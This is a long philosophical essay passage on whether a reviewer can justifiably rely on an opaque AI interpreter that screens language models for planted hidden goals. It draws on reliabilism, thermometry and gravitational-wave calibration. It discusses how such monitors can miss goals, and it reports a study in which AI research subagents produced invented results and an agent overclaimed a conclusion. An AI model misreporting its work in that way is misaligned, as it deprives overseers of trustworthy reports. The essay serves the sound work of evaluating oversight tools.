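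Burge's argument has a further problem when applied to language models. Its first step treats an intelligible message as a sign of reason. That was a fair assumption about the programs of 1998, which printed a mathematical result because someone had programmed them to do so after certain steps. But developers train a language model on huge amounts of human writing, and nearly everything it produces is intelligible, including its mistakes. A defender of Burge could reply that rational people wrote the training text. This explains why the model's sentences make sense, but it gives much less reason to believe a particular sentence about the inside of a network that none of those writers had ever seen.

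An interpreter that works by questioning the target model introduces another weakness. If it accepts the model's replies about itself without checking them, its finding depends partly on the output of the system under suspicion.

### Instrument or expert

Without a default right to trust the interpreter, the reviewer needs specific reasons to rely on it. People rely on thermometers and doctors for different reasons, so it would help to know which of the two an AI interpreter resembles. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks this about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, and concludes that such networks fit neither pattern.

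He divides instruments into two groups, and the Geiger counter belongs to the physical one. It holds a gas in a strong electric field, and when radiation knocks an electron loose, that electron frees others in a cascade large enough to detect. Users rely on the counter because a physical process connects the radiation to the click. They can rely on such a device without understanding the process, once they have found the conditions under which it works. Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

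Duede argues that deep learning models do not belong in this group, because a learned mathematical function produces their output and the computer's physics only carries out the calculation. An interpreter that reads activations is a slightly awkward case for him, because a causal path runs from the target model's activations to the interpreter's verdict, much as one runs from the warmth of a room to the height of the mercury in a thermometer. But a thermometer maker can mark a whole scale from a few test points because mercury expands in much the same way at 20 degrees as at 21, while no known law makes an interpreter respond to a new model as it did to the models in its tests.

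Simulations belong to Duede's other group, devices that carry out a procedure based on theory. Users can rely on a simulation if they know which principles it applies and when those principles hold. It may run through too many steps for anyone to check, but this is tolerable because each kind of step has a mathematical justification. Users of deep learning models don't know the principles involved, because the models lack what Creel calls functional transparency. Some researchers hope to extract the principles from the models. Duede replies that nobody has given a good reason to think the networks contain rules a person could understand, and that existing methods mostly show how a model responds to particular inputs.

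That leaves the comparison with experts. A physicist who can't judge a proof herself may believe the theorem because a respected mathematician has told her it is true and other mathematicians have checked the proof. According to Duede, these are good reasons only because someone has examined the proof and found it sound. He borrows this point from the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with a person who has the evidence. The reviewer reading the interpreter's report could trace it back to the interpreter's developers, but the interpreter is opaque to them too, so none of them has examined the grounds for its verdict.

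Bell, in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, still models AI systems as testifiers, because people now have to choose between AI "pseudoexperts" much as they choose between human experts. Bell recognises that most of the available vocabulary was made for humans. Duede does not think reliance on deep learning is unjustified. He expects the justification to come from scientists' experiments on the models themselves, and regards this as a new category that philosophers have yet to work out.

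### Someone who can answer for it

A human expert also differs from an instrument in that her colleagues can hold her to account if she was careless or dishonest. Koskinen argues that modern science depends on this. Research groups divide their work so finely that no member could vouch for the whole result, and a member often lacks the training to check a colleague's work. The group therefore needs trust, which philosophers distinguish from reliance. Trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed, as when a rope breaks. Trust in this sense is appropriate only towards someone who can take responsibility.

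Scientists have grounds for this trust because they document their work so that other experts can check it if needed, and they review one another's papers. Likewise, a biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it, because they understand it and can answer for how it works.

According to Koskinen, essentially opaque AI breaks the chain at this point. No one, including the developers, fully understands how the system reaches its results, so no one can take full and informed responsibility for them. Her example is a small printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. It looks like a jumble of colours to a person, but image classifiers label almost any photograph that contains it as a toaster, and it is still not entirely clear why.

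Instruments also have value judgements built in. A version of the reviewer's interpreter that flagged models more readily would probably have missed fewer planted-goal models and falsely flagged more clean ones. Its developers can defend the balance between these two errors if they chose it, but they can't defend criteria set by training, such as which patterns of activations count as signs of a goal.

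Some philosophers try to solve this problem by treating a scientist and her instrument as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard require the human to be able to monitor how the instrument works, which rules out opaque AI. Andy Clark drops that requirement, but Koskinen objects that the scientist would then be responsible for processes she knows nothing about.

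Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that developers can be responsible for an opaque system, and that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable in empirical science even when people do all the work. The history of aspirin supports the first point. Drug companies sold it for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they were still responsible for its effects.

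Ortmann (2025) offers a more direct challenge in *Of Opaque Oracles*, denying that AI creates any new problem here. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The program is opaque, but researchers have good reason to rely on it. In a blind trial in 2020, the organisers gave competing teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes were not yet public, then compared the predictions with the shapes found in the laboratory. AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100. Ortmann argues that we can rely on an opaque system without trusting anyone who understands it, provided that trustworthy researchers have properly carried out empirical tests that establish its reliability for the context in question.

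Ortmann still places trust in people, but in the testers instead of the designers. *Foundation models for research* draws a similar line for the large general-purpose models that scientists now use. The 2025 paper reserves trust for people and their organisations, and refers only to reliance on the models.

Ortmann seems to have the stronger argument. Koskinen's network of trust consists of people who can answer for having worked properly, and testers can do that. She acknowledges that scientists' own thinking is not fully transparent to them, so the network's members can't all have understood every process behind a result. She could fairly reply that testers can answer only for the cases they tested. This is a modest restriction for proteins, because laboratories can determine a new protein's shape and compare it with the prediction. The reviewer has no comparable way to determine a model's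 goals. Her testers also developed the interpreter and would like it to do well, so a second set of tests by people with nothing to gain would be worthwhile.

### AI agents that write up research

The comparison with experts also raises the practical question of how sound AI systems' conclusions are when they do research on their own. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have drifted away from the data it was built on.

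The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper received a 2 and the data-drift paper a 1.

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault without help, but the graders objected to the choice of data, some of which was artificial or hand-picked, and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. They also found the writing very hard to understand. In the data-drift project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called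 this "a huge leap".

Two cases can't establish how often AI agents fail at research. If agents succeeded on three quarters of such questions, they would still fail on two chosen at random about 6% of the time, and Kirgis and colleagues did not choose theirs at random. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team did repeat the data-drift project with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw many of the same failures. But writing a conference paper is a much broader task than examining a model for hidden goals, so the results don't show how often the reviewer's interpreter is wrong.

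They are more useful as examples of how an AI system's report can go wrong. The data-drift agent made the mistake of concluding that something did not exist because a short search had failed to find it. A report of "no hidden goal" could contain the same mistake, and the reviewer would not see it in the wording. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that their design may have contributed, because it required a paper and did not let the agent abstain. The reviewer should ask whether her interpreter could answer "cannot tell". If it had to choose between a warning and a clean report, a clean report may mean only that it found nothing.

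Dishonesty does not seem to explain the two rejected papers. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a better story. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper assigned part of the work by the main agent, reported invented or incorrect results. None of these results reached the final papers. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work, and it could do so because it had access to the experiments they claimed to describe.

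## Relying on a process because it is reliable

The reviewer can't check the basis for the interpreter's verdict the way the main agent could check the basis for its helpers' reports, but she does have a test record. Process reliabilism explains how that record could matter. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't follow the process. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) describes process reliabilism as the most developed and prominent reliabilist theory of justification.

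### Goldman's espresso machine

Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in 1979, starting from ordinary examples. Beliefs are usually justified when they come from sight, memory or careful reasoning, and unjustified when they come from guesswork, wishful thinking or hasty generalisation. Goldman's explanation was that the first three processes mostly lead to true beliefs, while the others often lead to false ones.

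In a passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Goldman compares a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make a good cup by luck, and that cup may taste just like one from a reliable machine. But the next cup from the same machine is likely to be good only if the machine is reliable. Similarly, if the reviewer's interpreter is right about the target model only by luck, her advice will be correct this time, but the interpreter will be a poor guide to the next model.

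Goldman's theory is externalist, which means that the facts that justify a belief can be ones the believer could not discover by reflection. A child who sees a dog is justified in believing that it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. An uncomfortable consequence is that two reviewers could receive identical reports with identical test records, yet only one would be justified in believing hers, and neither could tell which of them it was. This would happen if one reviewer's interpreter were reliable and the other's were unreliable but had done well in its tests by chance.

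Goldman did not say how reliable a process has to be. He thought that "justified" is a vague word, like "tall", and that a theory should not make it more precise than it is. The reviewer's interpreter was right about 80% of the planted-goal models and 90% of the clean ones, so in a batch with equal numbers of each, 85% of its verdicts would be true. But a process can be right most of the time and still be useless. If only one model in a hundred had a hidden goal, a program that always printed "no hidden goal" would be right 99% of the time. The interpreter's verdicts also have to depend on whether a model has a hidden goal, so the reviewer needs the error rate for each kind of model, not just an average.

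Reliabilists reject the first premise of the sceptical argument, that a person must be able to survey the steps that justify a result. As Beddor explains in discussing scepticism about the senses, the sceptic claims that justified belief is impossible whatever the world is like. The reliabilist only has to describe a way in which it would be possible, without convincing the sceptic that any particular process is reliable. The reviewer's belief could therefore be justified, but whether it is depends on how reliable the interpreter is.

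### Durán and Formanek's two steps

Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's theory to computers and call the result computational reliabilism. Their formula can be put like this:

If someone believes a claim at a given time as a result of a reliable computer simulation, they are justified in believing it at that time.

Here p is any true-or-false statement related to the simulation's results. It may be specific ("the results suggest a warmer Arctic") or general ("the results are accurate enough for their intended use"). The formula does not require S to survey m. Durán and Formanek argue that, because of essential opacity, scientists cannot judge a simulation's reliability by following its calculations and have to use procedures outside the simulation.

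Those procedures may be unreliable too. Durán and Formanek mention Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated households move if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Researchers use a random number generator to place the households at the start. If the generator is faulty and its numbers follow a pattern, the researchers cannot trust the simulation's results.

Goldman's theory does not require the researchers to justify their use of the random-number program, as long as the program is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this leaves too much of scientific practice unexplained, because scientists put great effort into checking their methods and arguing about which checks are any good. They accept that a researcher can be justified in believing a result without first justifying the method, but they add that she must give reasons if she claims that a checking procedure is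 reliable. This requirement brings back the JJ principle, according to which a method gives justified beliefs only if the method is itself justified.

The relation between the two steps is not obvious, but the most sensible reading is that the formula describes what makes a belief justified, while the second step describes what a person has to provide when she tells others that it is justified. Without this distinction, the second step looks unnecessary, because by the formula people are justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation even if nobody has any reason to think it is reliable. Someone who only wants to form a belief can stop at the first step, but the reviewer also needs the second because other people will act on her advice.

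The second step also starts a chain, because the reasons for trusting a simulation depend on other methods, which need reasons of their own. Durán and Formanek say in a footnote that they cannot say where this chain ends. This is a serious gap, because if the chain has no end, the sceptical argument returns with an endless series of methods in place of a trillion unsurveyable calculations.

In practice people stop at something simple enough to check. The reviewer's chain runs from the report to the test record, then to the developers' list of planted-goal models, and then to the logs of how they trained each model. An outside engineer could read some of those logs and confirm that the training took place. It would be reasonable to stop there if the only question were what the developers did, but no one can tell from the logs whether the training actually gave a model a goal.

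### Four sources of reliability

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of reasons to think a simulation is reliable. They consider verification and validation among the strongest because these depend on mathematics and measurement.

Engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly. They test whether they have implemented the numerical methods properly, whether the software works on the particular machine, and how large the rounding and approximation errors are. To validate the simulation, they measure how far its results differ from experimental ones. They then estimate how accurate it will be under the intended conditions of use and decide whether that is good enough. A simulation can pass verification and fail validation if it correctly solves equations that don't describe the real system well enough.

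The next source is robustness analysis, which is useful when theory and data are too weak to settle whether a model is right. Researchers build several models that differ in structure and check whether they all give the same result. If they do, the researchers look for the shared structure that produces it. Durán and Formanek take their account from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who wanted the models to differ in more than their settings, so that agreement would be hard to attribute to luck.

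Their example is a 2010 comparison by Marco Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation represented individual people and used detailed data about households and other aspects of the population to work out who would meet whom. The other, called GLEaM, divided the map into cells of 15 by 15 minutes of arc, assigned each cell to its nearest airport, and used census and flight data to move people between the resulting populations. It assumed that people within a population mixed evenly, apart from differences by age.

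The two simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the epidemic in GLEaM infected a 5% to 10% larger share of the population. Ajelli and colleagues attributed the difference to GLEaM's assumption that people mix evenly. Durán and Formanek conclude that there are good reasons to believe the core structures of the two simulations correspond very well to the actual timing of an epidemic.

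That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Ajelli and colleagues gave both simulations the same initial and boundary conditions, so a mistake in those could shift both peaks in the same direction. Durán and Formanek themselves say that robustness analysis leads to a conditional statement about what happens if a certain structure is present, and finding out whether Italy has that structure takes observation. The agreement makes it less likely that the timing came from a peculiarity of one program, but showing that the timing was right would require comparing it with a real epidemic.

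A technique's history of successes and failures is another source of evidence about its reliability. For example, software designers connecting a network of computers can draw on past experience of arranging them in a ring or a star. Such a history can mislead when people use an old method in a new setting. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996 after its navigation software tried to store a number in a memory space too small for it. The engineers had reused that part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without properly checking it against the new rocket's faster flight.

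Durán and Formanek regard expert knowledge as rather weak by itself because one expert's judgement can be idiosyncratic. Expert knowledge matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce. Experts choose a simulation's assumptions and decide which results are plausible. In the Italian study, for instance, Ajelli and colleagues described the 5% to 10% mismatch as expected. Such judgements help to catch absurd results, but they are not an independent check when the same people chose the assumptions.

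### Durán's three types of indicator

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory from simulations to other algorithms, including those that learn from data. He now uses the term "reliability indicators" for the methods, metrics, practices and forms of expertise that give reason to think a computational process is reliable, and sorts them into three types.

Technical performance includes accuracy, low error rates, sound handling of data and the techniques engineers use to achieve them. It covers most of the first three sources above. Scientific practice covers expertise and the extent to which an algorithm's concepts and assumptions draw on established knowledge. Durán's last type is the social construction of reliability, or social scrutiny, in which other researchers debate an algorithm's results, try to replicate them and decide whether to accept them. He doesn't claim that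 any indicator is decisive, and he expects their importance to vary from case to case and change over time.

Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to look for existing drugs that might help patients. It suggested baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The system had a good technical basis and drew on a graph of biomedical knowledge that linked diseases, genes and drugs. Ennio Favalli and colleagues then warned that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as the one that causes shingles, and so harm patients with poor immunity. The researchers who had suggested the drug largely accepted the concern, and work on the drug continued. Durán argues that only social scrutiny could have set these limits on the result.

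Favalli and colleagues could make their criticism because they knew how baricitinib acts in the body. An AI interpreter's finding of "no hidden goal" is harder for outsiders to criticize, because it doesn't describe a mechanism they could question. They would have to examine the interpreter's tests or run their own. The table applies the indicators to an AI interpreter and suggests where a reviewer's evidence is likely to fall short.

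| Indicator | Durán's type | What would count for an AI interpreter | What a reviewer is likely to lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Technical performance | Tests showing that the software examines the right target model and runs the interpreter correctly | A statement of the correct inference to compare with what the interpreter learned |
| Validation | Technical performance | Verdicts on models with known answers that played no part in training the interpreter, with both error rates | Known answers for models that nobody deliberately gave a goal |
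| Robustness analysis | Technical performance | The same verdict from interpreters with different designs and training data | A second interpreter that is unlikely to share the first one's blind spots |
| Track record | Technical performance | Past verdicts that later evidence confirmed or refuted | Any follow-up of the models the interpreter cleared |
| Expert knowledge | Scientific practice | Specialists who can judge whether the tests were suitable and the results plausible | Specialists whose own judgements about model goals have a known success rate |
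| Link to established theory | Scientific practice | An explicit account of what makes a tendency a goal, which the tests follow | An account that the field accepts |
| Social scrutiny | Social construction of reliability | Outsiders who repeat the tests, search for missed goals and publish what they find | Outsiders with enough access, and enough time before the decision |

With enough money and cooperation, the reviewer could close some of these gaps by getting a second interpreter or an independent round of tests. Money could not close the gap in the first row, because nobody wrote down the inference that the interpreter should make. Validation therefore matters more for an AI interpreter than for an ordinary simulation, where scientists can check the program against its equations.

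The interpreter's track record is weaker evidence than it looks, because its false alarms are more likely to be discovered than its misses. Engineers will investigate a warning and may find that it was false, but they usually stop looking after a clean report. An interpreter with a hundred clean reports and no known misses might still have missed several goals.

### The face classifier and the word "goal"

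Good technical performance can also support the wrong conclusion. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to label faces as criminal or non-criminal. About 1,120 of the photographs showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Durán puts the network's accuracy at about 95%.

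The figure is really a score of 0.954 on the same kind of measure used for the aftershock forecasts. If we picked one photograph at random from each group, the network would have about a 95% chance of giving the higher "criminal" score to the one from the criminal group. This is different from the share of photographs it labels correctly. Still, the score is high, and Wu and Zhang tried to rule out an obvious explanation for it. When they retrained the network with the two labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as tossing a coin. They concluded that they had found a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

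The retraining suggests that the two sets of photographs really did differ in some way, but it doesn't show how. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach a course on misleading uses of data, suggested that the network may have learned to detect smiles, which seemed more common in the photographs of people without convictions.

Durán's objection would apply even if the photographs had been perfectly matched. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on the law and its enforcement, and explaining crime requires psychology and the study of social and economic conditions. Wu and Zhang's network had only facial traits and two labels. Durán compares it to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. In a later article, *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) calls accuracy an incorrect indicator in this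 case because it could not establish the kind of reliability that Wu and Zhang were claiming.

A reliabilist can say this even though the network's outputs were mostly right and a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are mostly true. Reliability in Durán and Formanek's formula is relative to a statement, p, and a process can be reliable for one statement and unreliable for another. Wu and Zhang had evidence that, within their own collection, the network was reliable for "this photograph belongs with the convicted or wanted group", but none that it was reliable for "this face shows that its owner is a criminal". Testing more photographs with the same labels would have made them surer of the network's reliability for the first statement, but not for the second.

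The reviewer has to be equally careful about the word "goal". The labels in her test record describe what the developers trained each model to do, while a goal claim is about whether a model tends to pursue an outcome. Suppose the developers trained one test model to favour a particular supplier. It might have learned to pursue that supplier's sales, so that when a user asks only about rival firms, it exaggerates their delivery times. Or it might have learned only a narrower habit of writing the supplier's name whenever someone asks where to buy something. The developers would label the model "planted goal" either way, but a model with only the habit does not pursue an outcome in the sense the reviewer cares about.

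If most of the planted-goal models had learned habits of this sort, the 80% would mainly measure how well the interpreter detects habits. The interpreter could be much worse at detecting a model that pursues an outcome by any available means. To justify the word "goal", the developers would have to say what they count as pursuing an outcome, then show that their planted-goal models do it in situations unlike those in their training. They can test this by changing a model's circumstances and watching how it responds. Wu and Zhang had no comparable test, because no experiment on a photograph could reveal that a face is criminal.

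### BonJour's clairvoyant

In a well-known 1980 objection to reliabilism, Laurence BonJour imagined a clairvoyant man named Norman. Norman's hunches are always right, but he has never checked them and has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power. He has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. The process behind his belief is perfectly reliable, so on the simplest version of Goldman's theory the belief is justified.

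BonJour thought this was plainly wrong. As Beddor recounts, he argued that Norman is irrational whether or not Norman believes he is clairvoyant. If Norman does believe it, he has no reason to, and a belief about the president that depends on it is no better. If he doesn't, he should be puzzled by his confidence about where the president is, because as far as he knows he has no way of finding out.

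A later example from Keith Lehrer is closer to the reviewer's situation because it involves a machine. A surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in a patient's head, together with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. The patient, Mr Truetemp, finds himself believing that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He is right, but he has no reason to think that he can tell the temperature so precisely.

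Goldman replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his hunch. Norman could reason that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed by now, since he would keep having inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. He hasn't noticed this, so he probably isn't clairvoyant. Philosophers call such a reason a defeater, because it takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. Goldman had allowed for defeaters from the start. In his theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and nothing defeats it.

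Beddor tests the reply by imagining Norman as a baby with the same power, sensing that his father is in the kitchen. The baby is too young to have expected evidence. Beddor is inclined to think the baby's belief is justified, though he acknowledges that some people still find it suspect. If Beddor is right, the adult Norman's mistake is ignoring what he already knows, and reliability can be enough for someone who has no reason for doubt.

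A reviewer, unlike a baby, knows that AI systems often make mistakes, and she would expect the developers of a good interpreter to have tested it and to say so. If her interpreter's report had come without a test record, she would have had a reason to doubt it even if the interpreter were excellent, and she would have been in the adult Norman's position. Because she has a test record, she is in a better position than Norman, as long as nothing else defeats her belief.

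Defeaters don't have to be true. Suppose a colleague tells the reviewer that the developers examined the wrong model. The colleague is usually right but has misread a file name this time. The interpreter's verdict is as reliable as before, yet the reviewer can no longer simply believe it. If the developers then show her the correct file, her justification returns. Reliabilists find this hard to explain by reliability alone. Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the person had another reliable process available that would have led her to give it up, such as believing her colleague. But that process is still available after the developers have corrected the mistake, so on his proposal her belief would stay defeated.

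Goldman also said that a person need only consider the evidence she already has, and can be justified in a belief even if searching further would have changed her mind. This standard may be fair for someone glancing out of a window to check for rain, but it is too lenient for a reviewer, whose job includes asking for evidence that the developers have not volunteered.

### Alvarado's three challenges

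The clairvoyant is a problem for reliabilism in general. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises three problems for the computational version. The first is how indicators pass warrant (whatever gives a person the right to believe something) to an algorithm's outputs. The second is whether anyone can assess a device's reliability without considering its internal features. The third is the errors that opacity hides.

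The reviewer's case shows the problem about warrant. Suppose she learns that the interpreter's developers are distinguished, their code is tidy and a good journal has accepted their paper. These facts are encouraging, but it is hard to say how much more probable they make the verdict that this target model has no hidden goal. Durán says he will not discuss how indicators confer reliability, and compares them to the familiar reasons for trusting a microscope, such as the use of optics in its design. Durán and Formanek also offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

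A defender could reply that the reliability of the process justifies the belief, and that the indicators are only evidence of this reliability. This is a good reply, but it makes some indicators far more valuable than others. An error rate from well-designed tests is direct evidence of how often the verdicts are wrong, while tidy code is evidence only that certain mistakes are less likely. The reviewer therefore shouldn't simply count indicators, because six reassuring facts about the developers would not make up for a missing error rate.

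Durán presents his theory as external to the algorithm, which makes the question about internal features awkward for him. He imagines BenevolentAI*, a version of BenevolentAI that picks out a drug by data analysis alone, without the biomedical knowledge. He holds that researchers would have less justification for believing its suggestion, at least until clinical trials had supported it. But the two versions differ in what their designers built into them, which is an internal feature. Verification also involves looking at the code.

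So computational reliabilism needs some knowledge of what is inside a device, but its main claim, that nobody has to survey every step, still stands. A doctor can know that a blood test responds to a particular protein without following each chemical reaction, and can work out from this that a drug containing a similar protein might cause a false result. The reviewer lacks even this modest knowledge of her interpreter, so she can't predict which models it will give false results for. This makes it harder to decide whether error rates from one set of models apply to another.

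Hidden errors are the most serious of the three problems for her. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who complained that when a deep-learning system goes wrong, people "don't have a clue" what to fix. The fault may lie in the program, in the method or in changed circumstances. Durán connects these faults to his indicators. An indicator may be inadequate because it holds only in certain conditions, as when a system is tested on bare faces and people then start wearing masks. It may also be incorrect, like the accuracy of the criminal-face network, or missing.

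His example of a missing indicator is NarxCare, a system that scores patients for their risk of misusing drugs. It flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility nobody had considered when assessing the system. The error was easy to understand once found, and Kathryn had reason to complain because she knew she did not misuse drugs. There will be no such complaint from a target model with a hidden goal when the interpreter wrongly clears it.

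Durán proposes four safeguards against serious errors. One is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic; if it doesn't, it may have been chance. This helps with errors someone has already noticed. But if the interpreter can't detect a certain kind of goal, it may report "no hidden goal" every time, and the repeated answer will look like confirmation. Another safeguard is to give social scrutiny more weight, so that experts can overrule the other indicators when they question a result. For Kathryn, this would have meant a doctor checking her medical history. The reviewer has no such history to consult, so outsiders would have to build new test models with goals the developers hadn't thought of and see which goals the interpreter misses.

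Alvarado's problems concern how anyone could know whether the interpreter is reliable, and nothing so far shows that it isn't. A strict externalist might say that it doesn't matter how anyone could know. If the interpreter is reliable, the first of the two reviewers with identical files is justified, even if she could not answer any of Alvarado's challenges.

### Reasons the reviewer can give

The strict externalist may be right about what makes a belief justified, but the reviewer also has to advise other people. If they ask why they should rely on the interpreter, she can't just answer that it is reliable, because the second reviewer, whose interpreter is unreliable, would give the same answer with the same confidence.

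Courts already face this problem with forensic experts. Durán discusses experts who use facial recognition to place a suspect at a crime scene. When US federal courts decide whether to admit such testimony, they consider whether the method is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether its error rate is known. An expert whose method was reliable, but who had no evidence of this, would struggle to get her testimony admitted. The rule keeps out some good methods, but it lets the other side question the evidence.

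The reviewer needs the same kind of evidence, and it has to concern the statement she will make. Tests that only distinguish one training procedure from another therefore won't support a claim about goals without a further argument. She also has to address any reason for doubt that she knows of or could discover by asking.

Beddor's preferred solution is to combine reliabilism with its main rival, evidentialism, which holds that a belief is justified if the believer's evidence supports it. This combination suits the reviewer's job, whatever its merits as a general theory. If the interpreter is reliable but the reviewer has no evidence of this, her advice may be sound, but nobody else has a good reason to follow it. If she has good evidence but the interpreter is unreliable, as happened to the second reviewer, we may not blame her, but her advice could still put a dangerous model into use.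 Better evidence makes this second kind of failure less likely. Most of the evidence in the reviewer's file consists of two figures, 80% and 10%, which the developers could calculate only by assuming they knew which of their test models had hidden goals.

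## Measuring error rates when goals cannot be observed directly

Counting an interpreter's mistakes requires knowing the right answers. This is easy for many instruments. The makers of a pregnancy test, for example, can compare its results with a later scan. But an interpreter's developers have no independent record of a language model's goals to check the interpreter's findings against. Scientists once had the same problem with temperature, which they learned to measure before they had a thermometer they could trust.

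### Thermometers without a standard

The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and calls the difficulty the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, break the problem into steps. Scientists want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, that they cannot observe directly. They infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of liquid. This requires a law, X = f(Y), that converts heights into temperatures. But to find or test the law by experiment, they would already have to know the temperatures.

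Thermometer makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled, then divided the space between the marks into equal steps. The thermometers agreed at the two ends but not in the middle. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26.

In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He expected the mixture's temperature to be exactly halfway between the two, or 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree whether it is cold or hot. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption in 1808, and nobody could test it without a thermometer that both sides trusted.

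Henri Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist, reasoned that a type of thermometer could give true temperatures only if all thermometers of that type agreed with one another, a requirement he called comparability. So he varied things that should have made no difference. In results he published in 1847, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed more as they got hotter. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers filled with air at different densities agreed much better, staying within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

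Regnault's method needs only one assumption about temperature, that a real physical property has at most one value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. If two thermometers disagree in the same oven, we can know that at least one is wrong without knowing how hot the oven is. The method cannot show that thermometers which agree are right, because a broken thermometer that always reads 20 would also pass the test. Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, as Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

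The reviewer could ask the developers to run the interpreter several times on one model, changing only things that should not matter, such as the order of the questions. If the verdicts differ, at least one is wrong, whatever the model's goals are. But an interpreter can be consistently wrong, so the developers also need to test it on some models whose goals they already know.

Thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, but making these reliable took work. The best eighteenth-century thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point. De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists eventually got a dependable standard by fixing the pressure and putting the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. Granados Mateo quotes Chang's conclusion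 that if nature does not supply good fixed points, "they must be manufactured". Developers of AI interpreters make their own fixed points by training a goal into a model.

### Calibrating a detector for something nobody has seen

A manufactured signal is useful only if it resembles the real one, and physicists have argued about this too. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed to have detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. His detector was a large aluminium bar in a vacuum, and crystals converted its vibrations into an electrical signal. He reported about seven peaks a day, far more than theories of the universe allowed. Six other experiments found no gravitational waves, but Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

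Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises how the sociologist Harry Collins used this dispute to illustrate what he called the experimenters' regress. To learn whether gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector. They can't tell whether a detector is good until they know whether it gave the correct result, and that depends on whether the waves are there. People who build lasers can escape this circle because anyone can see whether a powerful laser vaporises concrete, but there is no such demonstration for AI interpreters. To tell whether an interpreter finds hidden goals where they exist, its builders must know where they exist, and they need the interpreter to learn that.

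Weber's critics tried to break the circle by calibration. They sent electrostatic pulses into their bars to imitate gravitational waves, and eventually persuaded Weber to do the same. The results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that calibration assumes the imitation affects the instrument in nearly the same way as the real signal would. One researcher questioned this assumption, because a pulse at one end of a bar is not much like a wave that acts on the whole bar. In a later note on the chapter, Collins added that Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the electrostatic calibration.

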